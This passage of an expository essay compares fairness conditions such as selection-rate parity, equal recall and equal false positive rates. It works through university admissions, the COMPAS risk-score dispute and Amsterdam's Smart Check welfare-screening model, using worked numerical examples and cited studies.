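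The government appealed. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the Treasury estimated that expanding the grant as the High Court ordered would cost up to 139 billion rand a year, and that the appeal judges questioned whether online applications excluded people without phones or digital skills. Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reports that the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November. About 8 million people now receive the grant. If 18.3 million still qualify, it reaches at most 44% of them.

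## Selecting applicants for scarce places

When a university has more applicants than places, each offer takes a place that another applicant could have had, as it does in programmes with too few places for people in need. But need exists before help arrives, whereas an applicant's qualifications depend partly on earlier schooling, and later success depends partly on getting the place. So some people who would choose balance among actual positives for a benefit prefer selection-rate parity for admissions.

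### What equal rates change

Suppose a university has 850 places and 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. An applicant is qualified (Y = 1) if they would complete the degree. The university currently admits 500 people from Group A and 350 from Group B. Selection-rate parity would give each group 425 places, which would also make the rejection rates equal. To reach parity, the university would drop the 75 weakest applicants it had admitted from Group A and add the 75 strongest it had rejected from Group B. Suppose 40% of those it drops are qualified and 20% of those it adds are.

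| | Group A now | Group B now | Group A, equal rates | Group B, equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 500 | 350 | 425 | 425 |
| Qualified entrants | 400 | 200 | 370 | 215 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 74% | 86% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 11% | 28% |
| Precision | 80% | 57% | 87% | 51% |

The number of qualified entrants falls 2.5%, from 600 to 585, but the effect on individual chances is larger. A qualified applicant from Group A now has a 26% chance of rejection, compared with 14% for one from Group B.

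The loss depends on how strong the applicants near the cut-off are. If the 75 people dropped were as strong as Group A's average entrant, and the university picked the 75 replacements at random from those it had rejected, it would lose about 54 qualified entrants instead of 15.

Very selective universities have many more qualified applicants than places. If this university had only 100 places and could recognise qualified applicants, it could admit 50 from each group without accepting anyone unqualified, so parity would not reduce the number of completed degrees. But recall would be 10% in Group A and 20% in Group B, so a qualified applicant's chances would still depend on their group.

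### Reasons for equal rates

Grades and test scores reflect people's opportunities as well as their ability. By age 16, poor children in England who were high achievers at seven have fallen behind richer children who had average results at seven. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) cites a finding that 8% of lower-income American students use a test preparation service, compared with 78% of high-income students.

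Admission test scores may understate how well disadvantaged applicants would do. *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (2019) cites a study of nearly 25,000 American law students in which students of colour had much lower admission test scores than white students, but the difference in their chances of passing the bar exam was too small to justify the gap in admission rates. The study covers only admitted students, so it cannot show how rejected applicants would have done.

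Admission can also make an applicant qualified by the time outcomes are recorded. Suppose that good teaching enables some of Group B's unqualified entrants to complete the degree, because poor schools had held them back, while nobody in Group A gains in this way. Equal rates admit 210 unqualified entrants from Group B instead of 150. If the teaching works for a quarter of these entrants under each policy, both policies produce about 638 graduates. If it works for more than a quarter, equal rates produce more graduates than the current policy.

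The place may be worth more to someone with fewer alternatives, too. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, study this using a standard measure of social welfare. If uᵢ is the welfare of person i, the measure is

W = Σ uᵢ^(1 − α) ÷ (1 − α), or Σ log uᵢ when α = 1.

At α = 0, only total welfare matters, and a higher α gives more weight to people who are worse off. Suppose a place would raise a rich applicant's welfare from 2 to 3 and a poor applicant's from 1 to 1.8. The rich applicant gains more, so α = 0 favours them. At α = 1, the gains in log welfare are log 1.5 = 0.41 for the rich applicant and log 1.8 = 0.59 for the poor applicant, so the poor applicant is favoured.

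In one scenario, Chen and colleagues consider talented but economically disadvantaged university applicants. As α rises, the best policy selects more of the disadvantaged group and fewer of the others, so the two selection rates are equal at only one value of α. Concern for people who are worse off is therefore a reason to admit more of them, but it supports exactly equal rates only by coincidence.

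### When an unjust start calls for equal rates

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, spell out and then reject the principle that a university should equalise selection rates when injustice has caused the difference in qualifications between groups.

They begin with Friedler and colleagues' assumption that groups are equal in the underlying trait, and point out that this could mean either equal innate potential or equal abilities by the time people apply. "Life's bias" is whatever makes people with equal potential develop different abilities, such as worse schools. Measurement bias arises later, when tests or CVs misrepresent those abilities.

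Some of life's bias may be just. If children in one culture do better at school because their parents read them more bedtime stories, not everyone would call the difference unjust. Hertweck and colleagues therefore conclude that selection-rate parity should be used if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and there is either measurement bias or unjust life's bias. Applying this rule requires a view about which inequalities are unjust and evidence about their causes.

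They offer a counterexample to each half of the rule. In the first, discrimination has forced one group to live near polluting factories, so its babies are more often born with a severe disorder. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes recurrent migraines, and a perfect test identifies which babies need it. The groups have equal innate potential and the cause of the difference is unjust, so the rule requires equal treatment rates. But equal rates would mean treating some healthy babies or leaving some sick ones untreated, which would benefit nobody and could harm the group that had already suffered the injustice.

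In the second counterexample, drones rescue people from a flood. Each flight saves more lives in the crowded city than in the suburbs, so a system that maximises rescues makes the group living mostly in the city ten times as likely to survive as the other group. Injustice did not determine where people live, but everyone has an equal claim to rescue, so Hertweck and colleagues think fairness favours equal rescue rates, though they would balance this against the number of lives saved. They admit this example is less conclusive than the first.

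They conclude that the cause of a difference is not enough to determine which condition to choose, but they do not offer a better list of conditions to replace the rule. They conclude that the choice should also depend on how the decisions distribute benefits and harms. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) similarly argues that fairness depends partly on people's moral claims to a benefit, and warns that enforcing a fairness metric can harm people.

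The medical example is a weak argument against equal rates in admissions. Treatment in that example is not scarce, so an accurate decision is best for everybody. When places are scarce, some people lose under any policy, and those held back by bad schools have a complaint against a decision based on current ability. But the warning about harm still applies. In the running example, 60 of the 75 people added from Group B would not complete the degree without extra help. If they left with debts and no qualification, equal rates would have hurt members of the group the policy was meant to help. A university that adopts equal rates should pay for teaching support and check how many of the added students graduate.

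### The case for balance among those who would succeed

The university's current decisions already satisfy balance among actual positives. The qualified applicants from Group A who lose their places under equal rates can fairly object that they would have succeeded and that people less likely to succeed replaced them.

*On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) lists two standard objections to selection-rate parity, that it is not meritocratic and that it reduces efficiency. The paper adds that if legitimate differences between applicants explain the gap in selection rates between groups, parity may discriminate against qualified candidates.

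Parity can also conceal careless or hostile selection. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) describes three ways this can happen:

- An organisation may choose the wrong people because it does not understand a group. If the most talented members of one group usually study engineering, an employer that looks for economics graduates will overlook them while still hiring at equal rates.
- It may deliberately choose unqualified members of a group, then cite their failure as a reason to discriminate later.
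- It may treat the group as a whole equally but neglect part of it. A university could, for instance, fill all of a minority's places from its richest families.

An organisation could also pass a test of selection rates by choosing one group's members at random, but it would then fail a recall test. Makhlouf and colleagues note that organisations can game several fairness conditions, and that selection-rate parity is particularly easy to game.

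Equal recall is hard to measure, because a university, like a bank, cannot see how the people it rejected would have done. It also takes the existing number of qualified people in each group as given. If Group B has half as many as Group A because of poor schools, equal recall passes that inequality on to the next stage.

The best guide to choosing between equal recall and equal selection rates may be how much the place develops ability. A hospital hiring surgeons for immediate work needs people who are already competent, which favours equal recall. The case for equal selection rates is stronger for a first degree, especially if the university can help less prepared students catch up.

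### Whether lower standards create stereotypes

Some critics argue that different entry standards harm the people they are meant to help, because others come to see a group's graduates as less able. Antonin Scalia, later a Supreme Court justice, made this argument in 1979 about choosing a brain surgeon. Krishnamurthy and Edlin (2014) show in *Affirmative Action and Stereotypes in Higher Education Admissions* that a single standard does not remove the difference that causes such stereotypes.

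The study used scores on the ACT, an American college admission test, from a random sample of Black and white students. Black students made up 17% of the sample and averaged 17.1 points, compared with 21.8 for white students. If a college admitted everyone who scored at least 20, the top 60% of the sample, Black students would make up 5.3% of those admitted. That implies the college would admit about 19% of the Black students and 68% of the white students.

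The average scores of the admitted students would still differ by 1.9 points, because a larger share of the Black students would have scored just above the cut-off. A gap in average results among students therefore does not prove that a college applied different standards. To make the averages equal, the college would have to set a higher cut-off for Black students and admit even fewer of them. Precision parity has the same effect in the running example, where raising Group B's precision from 57% to 80% means admitting fewer people from Group B.

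Krishnamurthy and Edlin define a stereotype by differences in scores, so their argument does not cover the suspicion that a particular student got in only because of a preference. That suspicion would disappear if the preference ended.

### Dworkin on the right to a place

The argument for equal recall so far rests on the assumption that qualified applicants have a special claim to a place. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin challenged this assumption in The New York Review of Books in 1976, while discussing an applicant named DeFunis whom the University of Washington's law school had rejected. The school screened most applicants by their predicted grades, but a special committee considered every applicant from certain minorities. The school conceded that it would have admitted a minority applicant with DeFunis's record.

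Dworkin argues that nobody has a right to a place at law school, or to be judged only on intelligence. Schools look for intelligent students because society benefits from intelligent lawyers, and they may consider other qualities for the same kind of reason. The law school DeFunis sued also favoured former students returning from war, and he did not complain about that.

DeFunis did have a right to "treatment as an equal", which Dworkin distinguishes from equal treatment. If one of a parent's two children is dying of a disease and the other is uncomfortable, tossing a coin for the last dose of medicine gives them equal treatment but doesn't show them equal concern. By the same reasoning, the school had to give DeFunis's interests as much weight as anyone else's, but a greater benefit to the community could outweigh his loss. More Black lawyers might improve legal services for Black people,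 enrich class discussion and encourage others to apply.

Dworkin holds that a segregated university cannot use the same argument. The University of Texas, which rejected a Black applicant named Sweatt in 1945, could have claimed that the state's economy needed white lawyers because law firms would not employ Black ones. Dworkin says this claim relies on "external preferences", which are preferences about what other people should have. Here they rest on prejudice, and counting them makes a person's chances depend on how much others respect that person. The case for admitting more minority students does not need such preferences, since one can argue that a more equal society is more just whatever people prefer.

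If Dworkin is right, a university may consider both how its decisions affect society and who is most likely to graduate. But his argument does not support any particular selection rate, and it holds only if the policy has the expected benefits, which he calls a matter of controversy. A critic can also agree that nobody has a right to selection by intelligence and still hold that nobody should lose a place because of their race.

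### Choosing the pool

Bargh and colleagues show that under selection-rate parity, each group's share of the places matches its share of the pool. Someone therefore has to decide who belongs in the pool. The table divides the 850 places in proportion to three possible pools. The figures for the second and third pools are invented.

| Pool | People in Group A | People in Group B | Places for Group A | Places for Group B |
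|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applies | 1,000 | 1,000 | 425 | 425 |
| Applicants with the minimum entry grades | 800 | 600 | 486 | 364 |
| All 18-year-olds in the region | 4,000 | 6,000 | 340 | 510 |

Comparing applicants is easy, but it ignores people who didn't apply because of the cost or a lack of encouragement. A university can also improve its figures without admitting more people. If 200 people from Group B who would have been rejected decide not to apply, the group's selection rate rises from 35% to 44%.

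Comparing only people who have at least the minimum grades avoids counting those who could not take up a place, but any bias in the grades will also bias the comparison. Comparing the whole population takes account of barriers at every earlier stage, but holds the university responsible for inequalities it may be unable to correct.

A population share can be a ceiling as well as a target. Dworkin recalls that Harvard's president, A. Lawrence Lowell, argued decades earlier for a quota on Jewish students, who would have exceeded their share of the population if Harvard had selected on intelligence alone. Strict parity with the population would likewise limit the places for any group that does unusually well.

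The kind of institution matters as well. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education (2026) reports in *New Census Statistics Show Black Enrollments at All Levels of Education* that Black Americans make up a larger share of students at every level of education than of the US population. Those figures combine open-access colleges with the most selective ones, where the Black share is often much smaller.

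### Berkeley in 1973

The Berkeley example of conditional parity also shows that an auditor can reach opposite results by comparing selection rates at different levels. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) examined 12,763 applications to Berkeley's graduate departments for autumn 1973. The university admitted about 44% of 8,442 men and 35% of 4,321 women. If it had admitted both sexes at the same rate, it would have admitted 277 more women.

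Individual departments made most of these decisions. Of the 101 departments, 16 had no female applicants or rejected nobody. Among the other 85, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a total shortfall of 26 women, and six admitted significantly fewer men, with a total shortfall of 64 men.

Women had more often applied to departments that were hard to enter, and made up almost two thirds of applicants in English but only 2% in mechanical engineering. Bickel and colleagues therefore calculated the expected number of women separately for each department:

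expected women = number of women who applied × the department's admission rate for all applicants.

Added up across the university, the number of women admitted was 60 higher than expected.

Six majors, which DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* lists, show the pattern clearly.

| Major | Women as a share of applicants | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
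| A | 12% | 62% | 82% |
| B | 4% | 63% | 68% |
| C | 65% | 37% | 34% |
| D | 47% | 33% | 35% |
| E | 67% | 28% | 24% |
| F | 48% | 6% | 7% |

Together, these six majors admitted about 45% of the men and 30% of the women who applied. If men and women had applied to the majors in the same proportions, the admission rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*.

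Departmental admission rates are right for judging whether admissions committees favoured men. But they do not explain why the fields that women chose had so few places for each applicant, which the university could have changed by moving places between departments. Bickel and colleagues also assumed, without testing it, that male and female applicants in each field were equally qualified. Their data do not show who would have succeeded, so nobody can calculate recall from them.

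Comparing many departments also makes it more likely that at least one will look biased by chance. Considered alone, the result in the department with the strongest bias against women would occur by chance only 69 times in 100,000. Among 85 departments, the chance of finding at least one result that extreme was about 6%.

### Policies that change who gets in

*Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* compares three ways to admit more disadvantaged students. A university can change how much each test or grade counts, add bonus points for disadvantaged applicants, or reserve a share of places for them. Changing how much each test or grade counts does not use an applicant's background to calculate the score. A bonus has the same effect as a group-specific threshold, since adding 20 points to disadvantaged applicants' scores is equivalent to lowering their cut-off by 20. A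 quota fixes the share of places and lets the cut-offs vary.

In tests on data from thousands of university applicants, simple versions of these policies admitted more disadvantaged people without significantly reducing expected performance. The paper also cites evidence that bonuses and racial quotas increased the numbers of Black and poorer students at large public universities in Brazil.

**Percentage plans** offer places to the best students at each school. The University of Texas, for example, has used a Top Ten Percent Plan. Such a plan equalises selection rates between schools, and its effect on racial groups depends on how segregated the schools are. If most Black pupils attend mainly Black schools, many will be in the top tenth of their class, but fewer will be if they attend mixed schools where their average grades are lower than their classmates'.

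Among students who entered the University of Texas at Austin in 2009 outside the plan, Black students had a first-year grade average of 2.57 and white students 3.04. Justice Clarence Thomas cited these figures as evidence that racial preferences do harm. But Krishnamurthy and Edlin's example shows that some gap would be likely even under a single admissions standard, so the averages alone cannot show how much the preference contributed to the gap.

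In **contextual admissions**, universities consider the circumstances in which applicants earned their grades. Some in England and Scotland accept lower grades from disadvantaged applicants. In 2018, England's higher education regulator asked the most selective universities to close the gap in entry rates between areas where many young people go to university and areas where few do. The ratio of the two rates was 5 to 1 in 2017, and the targets were 3 to 1 by 2025 and 1 to 1 by 2039. The 2039 target is selection-rate parity between areas instead of racial groups, with the whole population as the pool.

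Predictors that include the applicant's group can treat the same record differently for different groups. For example, a model could learn that engineering is a sign of talent in one group and economics in another. Unlike a bonus, this can raise or lower a group's predictions, depending on whether its members do better or worse at university than their scores suggest. A university that also wants equal selection rates still has to choose its cut-offs separately.

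**Dropping admission tests** affects both who applies and how much the university knows about them. In Garg and colleagues' model, two groups have the same distribution of ability, but the university has less reliable information about one of them. For example, suppose ability is measured in standard deviations from the average, and the university admits anyone whose estimated ability is at least 1.5. The errors in grades and references have a variance of 0.25 for applicants from schools the university knows well and 1 for applicants from unfamiliar schools.

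When information about applicants is unreliable, the best estimates stay closer to the average, so fewer applicants reach the cut-off. Here 4.7% of applicants from familiar schools get in, but only 1.7% of those from unfamiliar schools. If everyone also takes a test whose errors have a variance of 0.5, the rates rise to 5.3% and 4.2%. But if fewer than about 41% of applicants from unfamiliar schools can take the test, requiring it reduces the number of them admitted.

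Access to tests matters in practice. Garg and colleagues cite a finding that for every ten poor students who score well enough for college, another five would do so but never take the test. After Berkeley dropped a test requirement for graduate applicants, applications from under-represented minorities rose by 82% for master's programmes and 42% for doctorates, compared with 19% for all graduate applications. But the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reinstated its test requirement in 2022, partly because scores helped it identify able students whose schools offered no advanced courses.

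In simulations based on applicants to the University of Texas at Austin, Garg and colleagues found that dropping the test improved both academic merit and diversity in some situations and worsened both in others. They also cite an estimate that banning the SAT, the ACT's main rival, would slightly increase the number of low-income students and barely change the number of students from under-represented minorities.

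### Enrolment since race-conscious admissions ended

The US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions in 2023. *Black Enrollment Falls for Third Straight Year, Asian Enrollment Rises* (Muir, 2026) reports that Black students made up 18% of the last Harvard class admitted before the ruling, then 14%, 11.5% and, in autumn 2026, 9.3% of the next three classes. The share of Asian American students rose from 37% to 43.2% over the same period. Hispanic students made up 11.4% of the latest class, almost the same as the year before, when their share had fallen by five percentage points.

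Harvard now calculates these percentages only among students who report their race, so they are not directly comparable with figures that use the older method. In the latest class, 9% of students did not report their race, and Black students who did make up about 8.5% of the whole class.

Other universities show a mixed picture in autumn 2026:

| University | Black share of first-year students, 2025 | 2026 |
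|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 11.5% | 9.3% |
| Yale | 12% | 10% |
| Duke | 7% | 5% |
| Princeton | 5% | 8.4% |

The figures for Yale and Princeton also come from Muir. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education (2026) gives those for Duke in *Black First-Year Enrollment Is Down at Duke University*. Another of its articles, *Just Three Percent of Johns Hopkins University's First-Year Students Are Black* (2026), gives a share of only 3.1% at Johns Hopkins. *Black Freshman Enrollment Falls at Harvard and Yale* (Cane, 2026) reports that Columbia, like Princeton, saw an increase.

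Political Wire's *Black Enrollment Is Down at Selective Colleges* (2026) cites a broader count by the Associated Press, which covered 20 selective colleges. At almost all of them, Black students made up a smaller share of new students than in 2023, and at some the share was as low as 2%.

The timing suggests that the ruling reduced Black enrolment at many of these colleges, but other things changed too. Harvard required test scores again for the class that entered in 2025, and applications fell by 11%. They rose by 15% the following year, to 55,104. Enrolment also depends on who applies and who accepts an offer, so these figures are not enough to calculate each group's selection rate, let alone its recall.

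Harvard has also tried to attract more low-income students. It expanded financial aid in 2025 and began working with QuestBridge, a charity that matches high-achieving students from poor families with leading colleges. In the 2026 class, the share of students eligible for federal Pell Grants for low-income students stayed at 21%, while the share who were the first in their family to attend college fell from 20% to 17%.

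## Deciding whom to investigate, detain or penalise

Unlike a university place, a fraud investigation or a night in jail is something people want to avoid, so the strongest complaint comes from someone who did nothing wrong and was selected anyway. Punitive decisions therefore call for balance among actual negatives, which gives innocent people in every group the same chance of being selected. Neither selection-rate parity nor precision parity guarantees this.

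False negatives also matter, mostly to third parties. If a court releases a dangerous defendant who then harms someone, the victim has good reason to complain. Where victims tend to live near offenders, low recall in one group can make that group's neighbourhoods less safe. A court may therefore want to monitor recall in each group, although a defendant's claim to fair treatment concerns false positives.

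### The figures in the COMPAS dispute

In May 2016, ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, by Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu and Lauren Kirchner. The journalists obtained COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced a new charge within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists counted 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

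| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rated medium or high risk | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| False positives for each false negative | 1.5 | 0.8 |

ProPublica compared the two error rates. Black defendants had the higher false positive rate, and white defendants who reoffended were much more likely to have a low score than Black defendants who reoffended. Northpointe replied that July in *COMPAS Risk Scales*, by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, which compared precision instead. Among people with a medium or high score, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, so the rating was, if anything, slightly more reliable for Black defendants.

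Different base rates explain most of the gap in false positive rates. If recall and precision had been identical for both groups, the difference in base rates would still have made the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders.

Neither side noticed at the time that the data contained too many reoffenders. Matias Barenstein showed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that the journalists had applied a two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to people who did. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and also lowers precision, but it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, though it depends on arrest records.

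If a court uses the score to detain people or lengthen their sentences, ProPublica compared the right defendants. Northpointe's comparison helps a judge decide how far to trust a high score, but it does not measure how likely an innocent defendant is to get one.

### One cut-off can produce unequal error rates

The main objection to this view is that false positive rates can differ even when an agency treats equally risky people the same way. Suppose an agency knows the exact probability that each claimant has committed fraud. Some claimants have a probability of 60% and the rest 20%, and the agency investigates anyone above 50%. Groups C and D each contain 1,000 claimants.

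| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants at 60% risk, all investigated | 500 | 200 |
| – honest | 200 | 80 |
| Claimants at 20% risk, none investigated | 500 | 800 |
| – honest | 400 | 640 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |

An honest person in Group C is three times as likely to be investigated, even though the agency used the same cut-off for everyone and made no mistake about anybody's risk. The gap arises because a larger share of Group C's honest members are high-risk.

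Economists call this problem inframarginality. The choice of cut-off matters for people whose risk is close to it, but the false positive rate is an average that also includes people whose risk is far from it. If 600 more claimants with almost no risk joined Group C, its false positive rate would fall from 33% to 17% without making anyone already in the group better off.

Equalising the false positive rates would mean either investigating more honest people or catching fewer fraudsters. The agency could investigate 200 of the low-risk claimants in Group D, which would raise that group's false positive rate to 33%. It would catch 40 more fraudsters but also investigate 160 more honest people, without sparing anyone in Group C. Or it could drop 333 of the 500 investigations in Group C, which would spare 133 honest people but let 200 fraudsters go.

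Corbett-Davies and colleagues used data on defendants from Broward County to compare a single cut-off with separate cut-offs that gave Black and white defendants equal false positive rates. They assumed that the courts would detain 30% of defendants in either case. With separate cut-offs, released defendants would commit an estimated 7% more violent crime, and 14% of the people detained would be low-risk defendants whom the single cut-off would have released.

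### Long's case against equal false positive rates

The philosopher Robert Long goes further in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021), arguing that equality of false positive rates is morally irrelevant and does not measure fairness at all. He therefore disagrees with the many researchers who describe a trade-off between calibration and equal false positive rates, because that description assumes that both matter morally.

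The table shows why someone might agree. Equal false positive rates are attractive because it seems wrong for an innocent person to run a greater risk on account of their group. But an honest claimant at 60% risk is investigated in either group, and one at 20% risk is not, so moving a claimant from Group C to Group D without changing their risk would not change their treatment. On this view, the false positive rates of 33% and 11% differ only because the groups contain different mixes of risk, and an honest claimant cannot cite them as evidence that the agency has wronged them.

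This argument is strong when the risk estimates are as good as the agency could reasonably make them, but weaker otherwise, because a risk score also depends on how much the agency knows. Of the 500 people in Group C at 60% risk, 300 committed fraud and 200 did not, and the agency might have been able to tell them apart with better records. Perhaps many of the honest ones have irregular wages that resemble undeclared income, and the agency never asked for payslips. The score would still be calibrated, but honest members of Group C would be flagged because the agency lacked information it could have collected. A gap in false positive rates doesn't prove that this has happened, but it gives the agency a reason to check.

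### Hellman's reply

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman had already defended comparing error rates across groups on similar grounds. She argues that equal precision bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant, because it ensures that a high score means the same thing in every group. But fairness, she says, usually concerns what the judge should do, which also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

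Hellman also considers the ratio of false positives to false negatives. Anyone who sets a cut-off has to decide how many innocent people it is acceptable to detain to avoid releasing one dangerous person. In the COMPAS data, there were 1.5 false positives for each false negative among Black defendants and 0.8 among white defendants. If a ratio of 1.5 would have seemed unacceptable for white defendants, the system may be giving less weight to the interests of Black defendants. Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfair in themselves, and notes that more accurate predictions would reduce the problem.

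Her measure has the same weakness as the false positive rate. In the table, the single cut-off produces two false positives for each false negative in Group C but only one for every two in Group D, although the agency weighed the two mistakes the same way for everyone. She offers the ratio only as a warning sign, so this counterexample does not refute her.

Hellman's measure also differs from balance among actual negatives. In the running example, Groups A and B both have a false positive rate of 20%, but Group A has one false positive for each false negative and Group B has three. Someone persuaded by Hellman would still want to know why those ratios differ.

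Long and Hellman disagree less about what to do than their conclusions suggest. An agency that finds unequal false positive rates should first check whether its records are wrong or its information about one group is poor, and fix any such problem. If the gap remains, the agency can often help honest people more by raising the cut-off for everyone, or by making investigations less intrusive, than by investigating extra low-risk people to equalise the rates. Separate cut-offs for each group are easiest to defend where the agency has good reason to distrust its estimates for one group and can't soon improve them.

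### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Few governments have chosen a fairness condition as openly as Amsterdam did for Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. When someone applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. The city finds nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people, find more errors among those it investigated, and treat groups more equally.

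The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, to calculate a risk score, and it flagged applicants with scores above 0.56 for investigation. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as obvious proxies such as postcodes.

The designers also had to choose a fairness condition. From the three measures that the city's fairness tree offers for punitive decisions, they picked the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the total number of people in the group. The journalists who analysed the model explain in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that the city wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It rejected a comparison among the people flagged because it thought that measure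 was about efficiency.

The false positive share is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which divides the same mistakes by the group's actual negatives only:

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate).

The original model gave these results.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of everyone | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone (false positive share) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
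| Wrongly flagged, as a share of actual negatives (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Non-Dutch applicants were 29% worse off by the city's measure and 70% worse off by the false positive rate, but Dutch applicants were worse off by the last measure.

The difference between the first two comparisons comes from the recorded base rates, which these figures imply were about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. A group with a higher base rate has proportionally fewer actual negatives, and only actual negatives can be false positives. If the city had reduced the false positive share of non-Dutch applicants to 13.70%, the same as for Dutch applicants, their false positive rate would still have been 34%. Someone who had filled in the form correctly would therefore have been about 1.3 times as likely to be investigated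 if they were not Dutch.

The false positive rate would therefore have been the better choice for protecting honest applicants. The share is easier to calculate, though, because, as with precision, an agency has to check only the applications it flagged.

Lighthouse Reports does not specify which data produced the figures in the table. The high base rates suggest that the figures came from the past investigations that the city used to train and test the model, more than half of which had found an application worth investigating. But the 29% gap is close to the 30% gap that the journalists report for a later test on new applications. Either way, the table cannot show what share of Amsterdam's ordinary applicants made errors.

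### Reweighting and the pilot

That later test covered applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications that the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be false positives than Dutch people, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. Unlike the model's mistakes, theirs fell more heavily on women and Dutch people.

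The designers responded by reweighting the training data. For example, suppose 60 of 100 past non-Western cases contained errors, compared with 40 of 100 Western ones. Each non-Western case with an error would get a weight of 0.83, and each one without an error a weight of 1.25, so that both kinds have the same total weight. For the Western cases, the two weights would be swapped. The model is then less likely to treat facts correlated with nationality, such as a short housing record, as signs of error.

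This gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share on the test data. Pulitzer Center reports that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the city corrected only for nationality. The gap between men and women remained, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could discriminate against migrant women even if it treated migrants as a whole fairly.

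Welfare recipients had objected earlier and more broadly. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to drop some of the variables but then called for an end to the experiment. It argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, a system with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% would flag 24 fraudsters and 97 honest people for every 1,000 applicants, however evenly it divided those 97 between groups. The city was also looking for innocent errors, which are more common than fraud, so a smaller share of the people it flagged would have been flagged wrongly.

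The pilot ran for about three months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. This time, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better than they were at picking applications that deserved investigation.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The city went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch people. The algorithm's public register entry, Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, marks it as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more accurate than the caseworkers.

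### What went wrong, and what the fairness condition had to do with it

The choice of condition explains some of these results. Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened the gap in the share of flagged applicants who had made a mistake. This is to be expected, because flagged non-Dutch applicants were already more likely to have made one, and reducing their false positives increased the difference. One change can also narrow several gaps together, so the journalists go too far when they say that reducing one kind of bias always increases another. For instance, flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants would have narrowed the gaps in both the false positive rate and the selection rate.

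The city's choice of which groups to correct for probably explains why parents fared worse. Neither that choice nor the choice of fairness condition explains why the gaps reversed in the pilot, since the model met the condition before the pilot but not during it.

The cut-off is the most likely reason for the excess investigations. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. If 7% is also the true share of applications worth investigating, and the training data were otherwise representative, a score of 0.56 from a model trained on evenly divided cases would correspond to a real probability of about 9%. As Lighthouse Reports notes, the city could have raised the cut-off and flagged fewer people. That would not necessarily have removed the bias against women and Dutch applicants.

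The labels were unreliable too. The city admitted that "worth investigating" was open to interpretation, and the labels came from the same kind of staff whose judgement the model was meant to improve on. If investigators had been too suspicious of one nationality, the bias test could have missed this, because it used the same kind of judgement to decide which flags were mistaken.

A change in the applicants could have caused the reversal. Reweighting corrected a pattern in past investigations. If that pattern was weaker among the 2023 applicants, the same correction would have been too large and would have shifted mistakes onto Dutch applicants. Running the original and the reweighted model on the same pilot applications would help test this explanation.

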